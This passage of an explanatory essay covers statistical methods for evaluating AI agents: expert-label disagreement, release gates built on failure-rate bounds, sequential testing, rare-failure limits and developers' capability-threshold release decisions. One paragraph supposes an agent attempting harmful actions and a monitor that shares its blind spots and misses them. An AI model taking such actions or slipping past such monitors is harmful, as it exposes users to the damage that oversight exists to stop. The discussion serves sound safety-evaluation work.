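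If experts split 90 to 10 on every case, another expert can expect to score 90%, and has over a 99% chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If they split 60 to 40, the expected score is 60%, and the chance of scoring 80 or more is only about 1 in 60,000. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin can expect 50% in both cases. The expert's lead over the coin-tosser shrinks from 40 points to 10 as experts disagree more, and a small test may not detect a 10-point lead.

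The calculation is right for an expert whose answers vary in the same way as their colleagues', but Elangovan and colleagues draw some conclusions from it that are too strong. An evaluator can still detect a lead of 10 points, though it takes about 23 times as many cases as a lead of 40. Agreement within a small panel also overstates p. If five raters each answer by tossing a coin, on average 69% of them will be in the majority, but a sixth rater who tosses a coin will match that majority only half the time.

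Elangovan and colleagues also state that any classifier's expected accuracy is 60% when p is 60%, but this does not follow. A model that always gives the answer most experts prefer would score 100% against the majority answer of the whole profession. Against the majority vote of five randomly chosen experts, it would score 68%, while an individual expert would average about 54%. A model that outscores doctors on disputed cases may therefore be better than they are at predicting the majority answer, and not just lucky.

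Elangovan and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the answer key, and three others were scored against it to measure human accuracy. The three averaged 95% on findings where the five were unanimous and 63% where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 100% and 60%.

The table compares the three radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 preview model on two findings. The F1 score combines the share of flagged X-rays that had the finding with the share of X-rays with the finding that were flagged. A perfect F1 is 1.

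| Finding | Panel's vote | X-rays | With the finding | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | Unanimous | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart | All cases | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Support devices | 3 to 2 | 50 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices | Unanimous | 345 | 158 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Support devices | All cases | 500 | 261 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

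For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 seems to equal the radiologists over all the cases but falls far behind on those where the panel was unanimous. An overall score can hide a gap like this, but the gap rests on only six X-rays with an enlarged heart. On accuracy, which uses all 162 unanimous X-rays, the radiologists lead by 98% to 91%. The result for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, is much firmer because it rests on 158 positive X-rays, but there the radiologists were already ahead on the overall score.

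The number of positive cases matters because F1 falls when a finding is rare. If a share m of the X-rays have it, the expected F1 is

2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With p at 90% and m at 1%, this is only 0.15. If one of 100 X-rays came from a sick patient, such an expert would wrongly flag about ten of the healthy patients.

Elangovan and colleagues also used about 200,000 mammograms, but these don't test the theory. No additional doctor had read them, so the researchers took the "human" answers from the same labels that determined the answer key, which guaranteed a perfect human score wherever the doctors agreed.

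Their remedy is to report scores separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of raters, cases and positive cases at each level. Some of their claims go too far, but this remedy is sensible because the choice of cases can unintentionally change the level of agreement. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists, but the researchers could assign labels to individual dermatologists for only 78 of the 318 usable cases. Those 78 had lower average confidence and a weaker consensus than the other 240, and that difference alone might make a score on them low.

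### Numerical tolerances set with scientists

Agents often produce numbers and programs instead of choosing from a list of labels, and experts can disagree about those outputs too. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on seven stages of a fruit fly study, from tracking the flies on video to comparing how they walk. They wanted to know whether a scientist would trust the agent's solution in place of their own.

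An agent passed a task that had correct labels if its score was at least (1 − ε) times the score of a scientist's published method. If a task had no correct labels, every number the agent produced had to be within ε of the scientist's. The researchers consulted scientists in the field to set ε for each task, allowing for the variation between valid solutions and for how much an error would affect later stages. Reasonable changes to ε made little difference to the results. Agents nearly always passed when classifying walking behavior and never passed when tracking the flies' bodies.

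A tolerance chosen without such advice can be meaningless. Horstmann and colleagues point to another benchmark, where a cell-counting task allowed an average error of 30 cells even though some images contained as few as nine. On those images, an agent could report no cells and stay within the limit.

They also propose, but did not try, using the distance between two scientists' solutions to the same task as the tolerance. This would replace a judgement about acceptable variation with a measurement of it. But two solutions give only one distance, which might be unusually small or large by chance. Mistakes in either solution would also affect it. Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in scientists' reference programs that had survived peer review, and a bug in one of two programs could make the tolerance far too wide. Several independent solutions, checked for errors first, would give a better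 standard.

### Work as good as a professional's

Other evaluations ask experts whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's, instead of defining a correct result. *GDPval* (2025), from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a budget. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

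Pairs of experts agreed on about 71% of *GDPval* comparisons. If ties are ignored and every comparison is equally hard, this means each expert gives the majority's verdict about 82% of the time. A single expert's verdict on one piece of work is therefore weak evidence, though much of this noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects. Raters decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

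The raters in the original study agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in *GDPval*, but raters agree easily when almost everything fails. Two raters who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time, so the high figure does not show that the raters agreed about which projects deserved to pass. At a success rate of 41.3%, two such raters would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again on the newer agents' work would be much more informative.

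### Whether averaging can legitimise error

All these methods rely on expert opinion, and many experts can make the same mistake. Suppose a biopsy would show that a lesion is melanoma, but 70% of dermatologists who see the photograph call it harmless. A reference distribution built from their answers gives "harmless" a probability of 70%, and a proper scoring rule would reward a model for stating that figure. Asking more dermatologists would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the mistake.

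*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that both AI models and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with each other was 0.275 on these images and 0.456 on ordinary ones. They agreed less than usual but more than chance would explain, so some of them were probably making the same mistakes.

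One reply is that a majority vote is worse, because it would store "harmless" as the only correct answer, whereas the distribution records that 30% suspected cancer. Stutz and colleagues accept that their method may not converge on the truth as more raters are added, because its model of how raters behave may be wrong. They point out that every benchmark built on human labels depends on such a model, usually an unstated one. An evaluator who states the model can vary it and see whether the conclusions change.

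When experts disagree, it is better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions. If a biopsy is available, its result should replace their vote. But such evidence can be ambiguous too. *The problem with the 'truth'* reports that scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict in endometriosis, and recommends labels that express how likely the disease is.

Evaluators can also ask raters for their reasons and treat mistakes differently from ambiguity. If two experts prefer different flights from Boston to Denver because one values a short journey and the other a low price, both flights belong in the acceptance set. A rater who approves a $450 flight has overlooked the $400 limit, and the flight is invalid even if every rater approves it.

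## Calculating when to test more, accept or reject

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the evidence about an agent, such as its failure count, permits deployment or requires more testing or safeguards. The gate needs three outcomes (accept, reject or test more) because the evidence may show that the agent is good enough, show that it isn't, or be inconclusive.

### A gate for a 2% failure rate

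Suppose a travel company will accept a flight-booking agent only if it fails in at most 2% of runs. The evaluator calculates two one-sided 95% bounds on the failure rate. An agent whose failure rate equalled the upper bound would have only a 5% chance of so few failures, and one whose rate equalled the lower bound would have only a 5% chance of so many. The gate works as follows:

- Accept the agent if the upper bound is 2% or less.
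- Reject or redesign it if the lower bound is above 2%.
- Otherwise, test more.

If there are no failures in N runs, the upper bound u on the failure rate satisfies (1−u)^N = 0.05, since the left side is the chance of N successes in a row at that rate. For large N, u is about 3/N.

| Failures | Runs | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% | Test more |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Accept |
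| 1 | 25 | 0.2% | 17.6% | Test more |
| 4 | 50 | 2.8% | 17.4% | Reject |
| 40 | 1,000 | 3.0% | 5.2% | Reject |

Fifty runs without a failure do not rule out a 5% failure rate, because an agent that fails that often would still pass all fifty about one time in 13. Given those fifty passes, a Bayesian evaluator with a flat prior would conclude with 95% probability that the failure rate is below 5.7%.

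One failure in 25 runs and 40 failures in 1,000 are both failure rates of 4%, but the company should respond to them differently. After 25 runs, the agent's true failure rate could still be well below the 2% limit or far above it, so the company should test more. After 1,000 runs, the company knows that the agent fails too often, because an agent that met the limit would fail 40 or more times in fewer than one in 20,000 tests of this length. More runs would not make the agent more reliable, so the developer should improve it or add a safeguard that catches its mistakes.

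A small test protects the company from bad agents, but good agents often don't pass it. The smallest test that can lead to acceptance is 149 runs with no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass it only 22% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the gate allows up to 12 failures, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time.

Measuring a failure rate precisely takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. For small failure rates, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the required number of random test cases as n ≥ (z/d)² × p, where p is the estimated failure rate, d is the acceptable error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. An evaluator would need about 3,100 cases to measure a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point.

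### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume that runs are independent. Suppose the 300 successful runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent either always or never fails a given task. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

Failures can also come in streaks, for instance when a website goes down. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the one before it failed. Suppose this probability is 90% for an agent with an overall failure rate of 2%. In a simple model of streaks, the agent would get through 149 runs without a failure 72% of the time, compared with 5% if the runs were independent.

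The runs must also represent the work the agent will do after release. Suppose the company tests only return flights, but a tenth of its customers want three-city trips. If the agent fails on 30% of those trips, it will fail at least 3% of the time in use.

If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently successful runs doubles to 2.0%, and the agent barely passes.

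### Detecting a difference between two agents

A company may instead want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives a formula for how many times each agent must repeat the whole benchmark:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between repeats, and Δ is the true difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median σ in the study was 1.5 percentage points. At that σ, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.8 × 0.75)² = 8.8, or about nine repeats per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 attempts per agent on the study's 500 problems. With one repeat per agent, an evaluator would detect a true 2-point difference only about 16% of the time.

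The number of repeats needed depends heavily on σ. Detecting a 1-point difference takes eight repeats at the study's smallest standard deviation (0.7 points) and 51 at its largest (1.8). The formula assumes that σ is known and that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the study's 12 configurations passed a normality test, but with only ten scores per configuration, the test can detect only large departures from normality.

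This calculation covers only the variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the gap between two agents' success probabilities varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 500 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives the average gap a standard error of 0.9 points, however many times the evaluator repeats each task. To detect a 1-point difference that would hold for other tasks of the same kind, the evaluator would need more than 3,000 tasks.

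### When another test is worth its cost

Further testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the expected gain justifies the cost. This expected gain from deciding after a test instead of now is called the value of information. It is the expected uncertainty reduction discussed earlier, with the loss measured in money.

Suppose the travel company thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. Releasing the agent would earn $100,000 at the lower rate and lose $200,000 at the higher one, and holding it back would earn nothing. Releasing it now would lose $50,000 on average, so without more evidence the company should hold it back. With a perfect test, the company would release the agent only if the rate were 1%. That has a probability of 0.5, so the test would be worth 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000, which is the most any test could be worth.

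A test of 100 runs is worth less because its result can be misleading. The company should release the agent if it fails at most once, which happens 74% of the time if the failure rate is 1% and 9% of the time if it is 4%. The value of the test is 0.5 × (0.736 × $100,000 − 0.087 × $200,000), or about $28,000. The table compares three test sizes at $20 per run.

| Runs | Release if failures are at most | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
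|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $28,000 | $2,000 | $26,000 |
| 300 | 6 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $38,000 |
| 1,000 | 21 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Extending the test from 300 runs to 1,000 would cost $14,000 and add only about $6,000 in value. If the company had already seen 40 failures in 1,000 runs, it could practically rule out the 1% rate, and even a cheap further test would be a waste of money.

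Many evaluators can't quantify the consequences of their mistakes, and some instead use the precision of their estimates to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or have stabilised. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%. The scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

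However, the software can stop testing before the estimate is precise enough for the decision. In these trials, it stopped when an interval was less than 5 points wide, a threshold too loose to enforce a 2% limit. The software has a safeguard against stopping too early when the success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may reveal an important ability, but it has none for rare failures. An evaluator with a limit on failures could use the same safeguard by having the software count each failure as a "success".

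### More runs, more tasks or a better grader

An evaluator who needs more evidence has to choose what kind to collect. In the earlier example, an agent scores 65% although 80% of its work is valid, because the grader rejects 20% of valid work and accepts 5% of invalid work. Suppose the evaluator has run 100 tasks ten times each and estimated the 20% figure by checking 100 valid results by hand. If the tasks vary as much as in Milletarì and Kundu's example, the grader contributes 4.3 points to the standard error of the corrected success rate, the choice of tasks 3.5 and chance in the runs 1.7. The combined standard error, the square root of the sum of the squares of these three figures, is 5.7 points.

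| Next step | Extra work | New standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Double the runs per task | 1,000 runs | 5.6 points |
| Double the number of tasks | 100 new tasks and 1,000 runs | 5.1 points |
| Double the hand checks | 100 more results checked | 4.9 points |

Checking another 100 results by hand is the best choice here, and probably the cheapest. After that, the choice of tasks would be the largest source of error. The calculation assumes the grader's error rates are the same for every task, so an evaluator should spread the hand checks over many tasks.

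Checking the grader can also reverse a rejection. Before rejecting the agent with 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the evaluator should read those 40 runs. If 28 of them were valid bookings, only 12 failures would remain and the agent would pass, as long as the grader had not missed failures among the other 960 runs.

### Stopping when the results look good

The gate's bounds are valid only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks the upper bound after every run and stops as soon as it reaches 2% has extra chances to pass an agent by mistake. The bound reaches 2% at 149 runs with no failures, 236 with one, 313 with two or 386 with three. An agent with a failure rate of 2% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points and an 11% chance of passing by the fourth. Further checks would raise that chance again.

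An evaluator can plan a few checks and make each one stricter. With four planned checks, they could use 98.75% bounds, which raises the number of runs without a failure needed to accept from 149 to 217. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a more flexible solution called a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step. This lets the evaluator stop at any time.

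Some of these methods work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each run that the agent will succeed. At full stakes, a success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.02 and a failure by 0.02. At half stakes, the multipliers are 1.01 and 0.51. If the agent's failure rate is 2% or more, the bets don't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator can therefore check the gambler's total after every run and accept the agent if the total reaches $20.

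| Failures so far | Runs needed, size fixed in advance | Runs needed, full stakes | Runs needed, half stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 152 | 302 |
| 1 | 236 | 350 | 370 |
| 2 | 313 | 549 | 439 |

At full stakes, being able to stop at any time requires only three extra runs if the agent never fails, but each failure adds many more. With smaller stakes, the test progresses more slowly at first but recovers faster from failures. The evaluator must choose the stakes before seeing each result, or average over several sizes.

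*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a different quantity, the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen in testing. Developers can often fix known failures or plan for them, so new kinds are the greater worry. This probability falls as testing reveals more kinds. Early sessions reveal many, which would make the gambler lose nearly all their money, so the paper also averages over gamblers who start betting at different times.

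They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of people using coding agents. A judge model's descriptions of the failures fell into 538 categories. At first, a session had about a 15% chance of containing a new kind of failure, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%.

Li and colleagues also show that a cheap, imperfect grader can reduce human labeling. When a model labeled most sessions and people checked a random share, the number of human labels fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. This is worthwhile if a human label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a session. A second method, which sent people the sessions where the model's labels were least certain, needed more human labels and more sessions than having people label everything.

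Evaluators may also want to choose tasks as they go and give more runs to those where the agent seems weak. Suppose 10% of bookings are hard and the agent fails 11% of them, while it fails 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2%. If the evaluator uses hard bookings for half the runs, the expected raw failure rate is 6%. To correct this, the evaluator weights each failure by that type of booking's share in real use divided by its share in the test. A failure on a hard booking counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and one on an easy booking as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the expected rate back to 2%. The method of Li and colleagues allows this if the evaluator knows the weights and limits their size. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals from adaptive testing generally become invalid if the evaluator keeps checking them and stops when they look good, and it offers a method that avoids this problem.

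### Comparing the margin with the uncertainty

Engineers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories face a similar decision without being able to test a complete weapon. They use a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which compares how far a system is from failing a requirement with how uncertain that distance is. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) gives the example of an electrical system that must deliver a minimum voltage. The margin is the delivered voltage minus the minimum, and it must be large enough to allow for variation among components and any uncertainty in the requirement.

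For the travel company's agent, the margin is the 2% limit minus the measured failure rate, and the uncertainty is the distance from the measured rate to its upper bound.

| Failures | Runs | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 point | 0.7 points | 1.4 |

Both agents have a measured failure rate of 1% and the same margin, but only the second passes the gate. A ratio above 1 means the upper bound is below the limit. A team can try to pass the gate by improving the agent, which increases the margin, or by gathering more evidence, which reduces the uncertainty.

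Pilch and colleagues advise against basing a decision on the ratio alone. A single figure for uncertainty doesn't show how much comes from variation and how much from ignorance. It also leaves out doubts about the analysis itself, as well as social, economic and political considerations. In a review requested by Congress, the National Research Council called the framework sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not identified all the critical requirements and margins and needed better methods for combining uncertainties. It suggested that they look into presenting results as the probability of a frequency. The release gate's result has a similar form, with 95% confidence (the evaluator's uncertainty) that the agent fails in at most 2% of runs (chance).

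A leaderboard can apply the same logic to rankings. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes AgentPulse, which scores 50 agents every hour. It calculates an interval for the difference between each pair's scores and leaves the pair unranked if the interval includes zero. With 80% intervals, 378 of the 1,225 pairs (31%) were unranked. Because so many comparisons would produce many wrong rankings by chance, Gao and colleagues also applied a correction designed to keep wrong orderings to at most 20% of those shown. This raised the number of unranked pairs to 613, half of the total.

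Declining to rank is a good rule, but AgentPulse's score is a poor measure of capability. Benchmarks count for only 35% of it, and the rest comes from popularity, online sentiment and developer community activity. The intervals come from past changes in this score, not from repeated runs of the agents. Among 11 agents, the score had almost no correlation with SWE-bench results (0.03). A company choosing an agent should apply the rule to success rates on its own tasks.

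### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million runs is too many. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in a million raises that to about 3 million runs, and a limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reports similar calculations made at NASA for systems such as flight controls, which may have to run for ten hours with only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way would not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first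 six bugs in an experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that science can justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability.

Agents can be tested faster than flight controls. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but quickly in testing, and developers can test many copies of an agent at once. If a run takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies could complete 3 million runs in three weeks, but 3 billion runs would take 57 years. The grader would also have to be very accurate, since a grader that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million runs.

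The main reply to this pessimism is that testing doesn't have to provide all the evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) accepts that road tests alone would require an infeasible number of miles, but argues that a car's design can justify high confidence before the tests begin. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also explains. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses the prior distribution that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

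Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is within a limit of one in 10,000 runs. Without prior knowledge, this takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. If the evaluator is already 80% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000, the most pessimistic prior puts the other 20% just above the limit, and about 17,300 runs without failure are enough. With 90% prior confidence, about 8,300 are enough. But if the evaluator is 80% confident only that the agent meets the limit, the most pessimistic prior puts all the probability at the limit or just above it. No number of successful runs will then raise the confidence above 80%, because test results can't distinguish two rates that are so close.

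*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this method could make the amount of testing feasible for an assessor who already has fairly high confidence. The method can't do this for the most extreme targets. If the failure rate limit is one in a billion and the evaluator starts with 90% confidence that the rate is ten times lower, they would still need about 830 million successful runs.

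Another reply is to add safeguards. If an agent attempts a harmful action in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one such attempt in 1,000, the harm would occur once in a million runs, and evaluators can measure each rate with a few thousand tests. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor catches this agent's actual attempts as reliably as it caught those in its own test. Butler and Finelli object similarly to running several independently written programs side by side, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates. If the agent and the monitor are similar models with the same blind spots, the monitor might miss half of the agent's harmful actions, and the harm would occur once in 2,000 runs. A simple rule outside the model, such as a payment system that refuses any charge over $400, is less likely to share the agent's mistakes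 and much easier to check.

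## How uncertainty about capability has affected release decisions

A developer that wants to know whether an agent could help an amateur make a biological weapon can't test this directly, so it has to use safer proxy tasks. Repeating those tasks can't fully answer the question, whereas a travel company can settle most of its doubts about a booking agent with a few hundred more bookings. Several developers have had to make release decisions with this kind of uncertainty.

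### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to Anthropic, a model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

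Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 reached this threshold. But according to its report on the safeguards, the model did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and the company could no longer rule the capability out. It released Opus 4 with extra measures against weapons-related misuse and tighter security against theft of the model. Under this policy, an inconclusive result leads to the same safeguards as a positive one, whereas the three-outcome release gate would call for more testing.

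OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code. The company's Preparedness Framework classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway and activated the matching safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that these included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review. A few weeks later, OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 for the same reason.

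The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, by ailabwatch, notes that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without the High classification. The new label therefore probably reflects a lower tolerance for doubt, or the wider access that came with the agent's tools, more than a jump in measured ability. This is not necessarily a fault, because if capability rises gradually and the threshold is vague, the label has to change between two similar models.

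### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has been an outside reviewer for this threshold, and its reviews show how the evidence changed during 2026.

In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain in its wording, giving a central estimate just below twofold and describing a higher figure as plausible.

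METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The table compares this with other estimates. The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the last comes from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

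| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, and possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Including other methods lowers the bottom of the range to 1.1, and neither range accounts for the possibility that the index measures progress poorly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two such concerns from METR's report. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR gave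 little weight to the staff estimates because employees answered quickly and a speedup for individual employees does not imply an equal speedup for the company.

A factor of 2 lies well inside all the ranges, so the measurements could not show whether progress had doubled. But Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company only expects the speed-up. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

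A good argument for deciding based on a forecast is that safeguards take time to build, and by the time a measurement is conclusive, much of the faster progress has already happened. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement, and a company under commercial pressure could make one that suits its interests. The forecast in this case was also uncertain. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

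METR disagreed with Anthropic more about timing than about danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

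The decisions compare as follows.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Anthropic's rate of progress (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was unknown | Whether it could significantly help people with basic training to make or use weapons of mass destruction | Whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | Whether AI had sped up, or would soon speed up, progress enough to meet the threshold |
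| Evidence gathered | Proxy tasks and outside testing | OpenAI's evaluations, with results close to o3's | Eleven weeks of outside assessment |
| Decision | Release with stronger safeguards | Release with stronger safeguards | Treat the threshold as met |
| What the public saw | A report explaining the decision | A system card | METR's conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |

The last row matters because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.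 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics, who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

McCandlish's argument may be right, but it leaves the public with more epistemic uncertainty than the company has. A reader of METR's report has to estimate how fast Anthropic is progressing and decide how far to trust METR's reading of evidence that nobody else can see.

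### What METR's time horizons can and cannot show

METR is also known for its time horizons, which people often cite in arguments about how capable agents have become. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates them. It runs each agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length in human time, t. The formula in METR's technical notes is equivalent to

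P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which is a shallow curve. It predicts that the agent would still complete 43% of eight-hour tasks.

A shallow curve makes the horizon very sensitive to small errors. If the agent's real success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes were 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would be about twice as long. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's view that the upper limit was probably noise from limited data.

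The suite mainly lacked long tasks, with only 14 that took a human eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR raised that number to 31 and the total number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR reports that the upper bound for Opus 4.5 then fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

More runs on the same 14 tasks would have helped much less. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent does the same on long tasks and has an even chance of success on the mixed ones. Milletarì and Kundu's formula then gives these standard errors for the agent's success rate.

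| Long tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 11.4 points |
| 14 | 60 | 11.0 points |
| 31 | 6 | 7.6 points |

The upper end becomes even harder to estimate when an agent passes most of the longest tasks. The evaluator then knows the horizon's minimum, but has seen too few failures to know the task length at which the success rate drops below half. By early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

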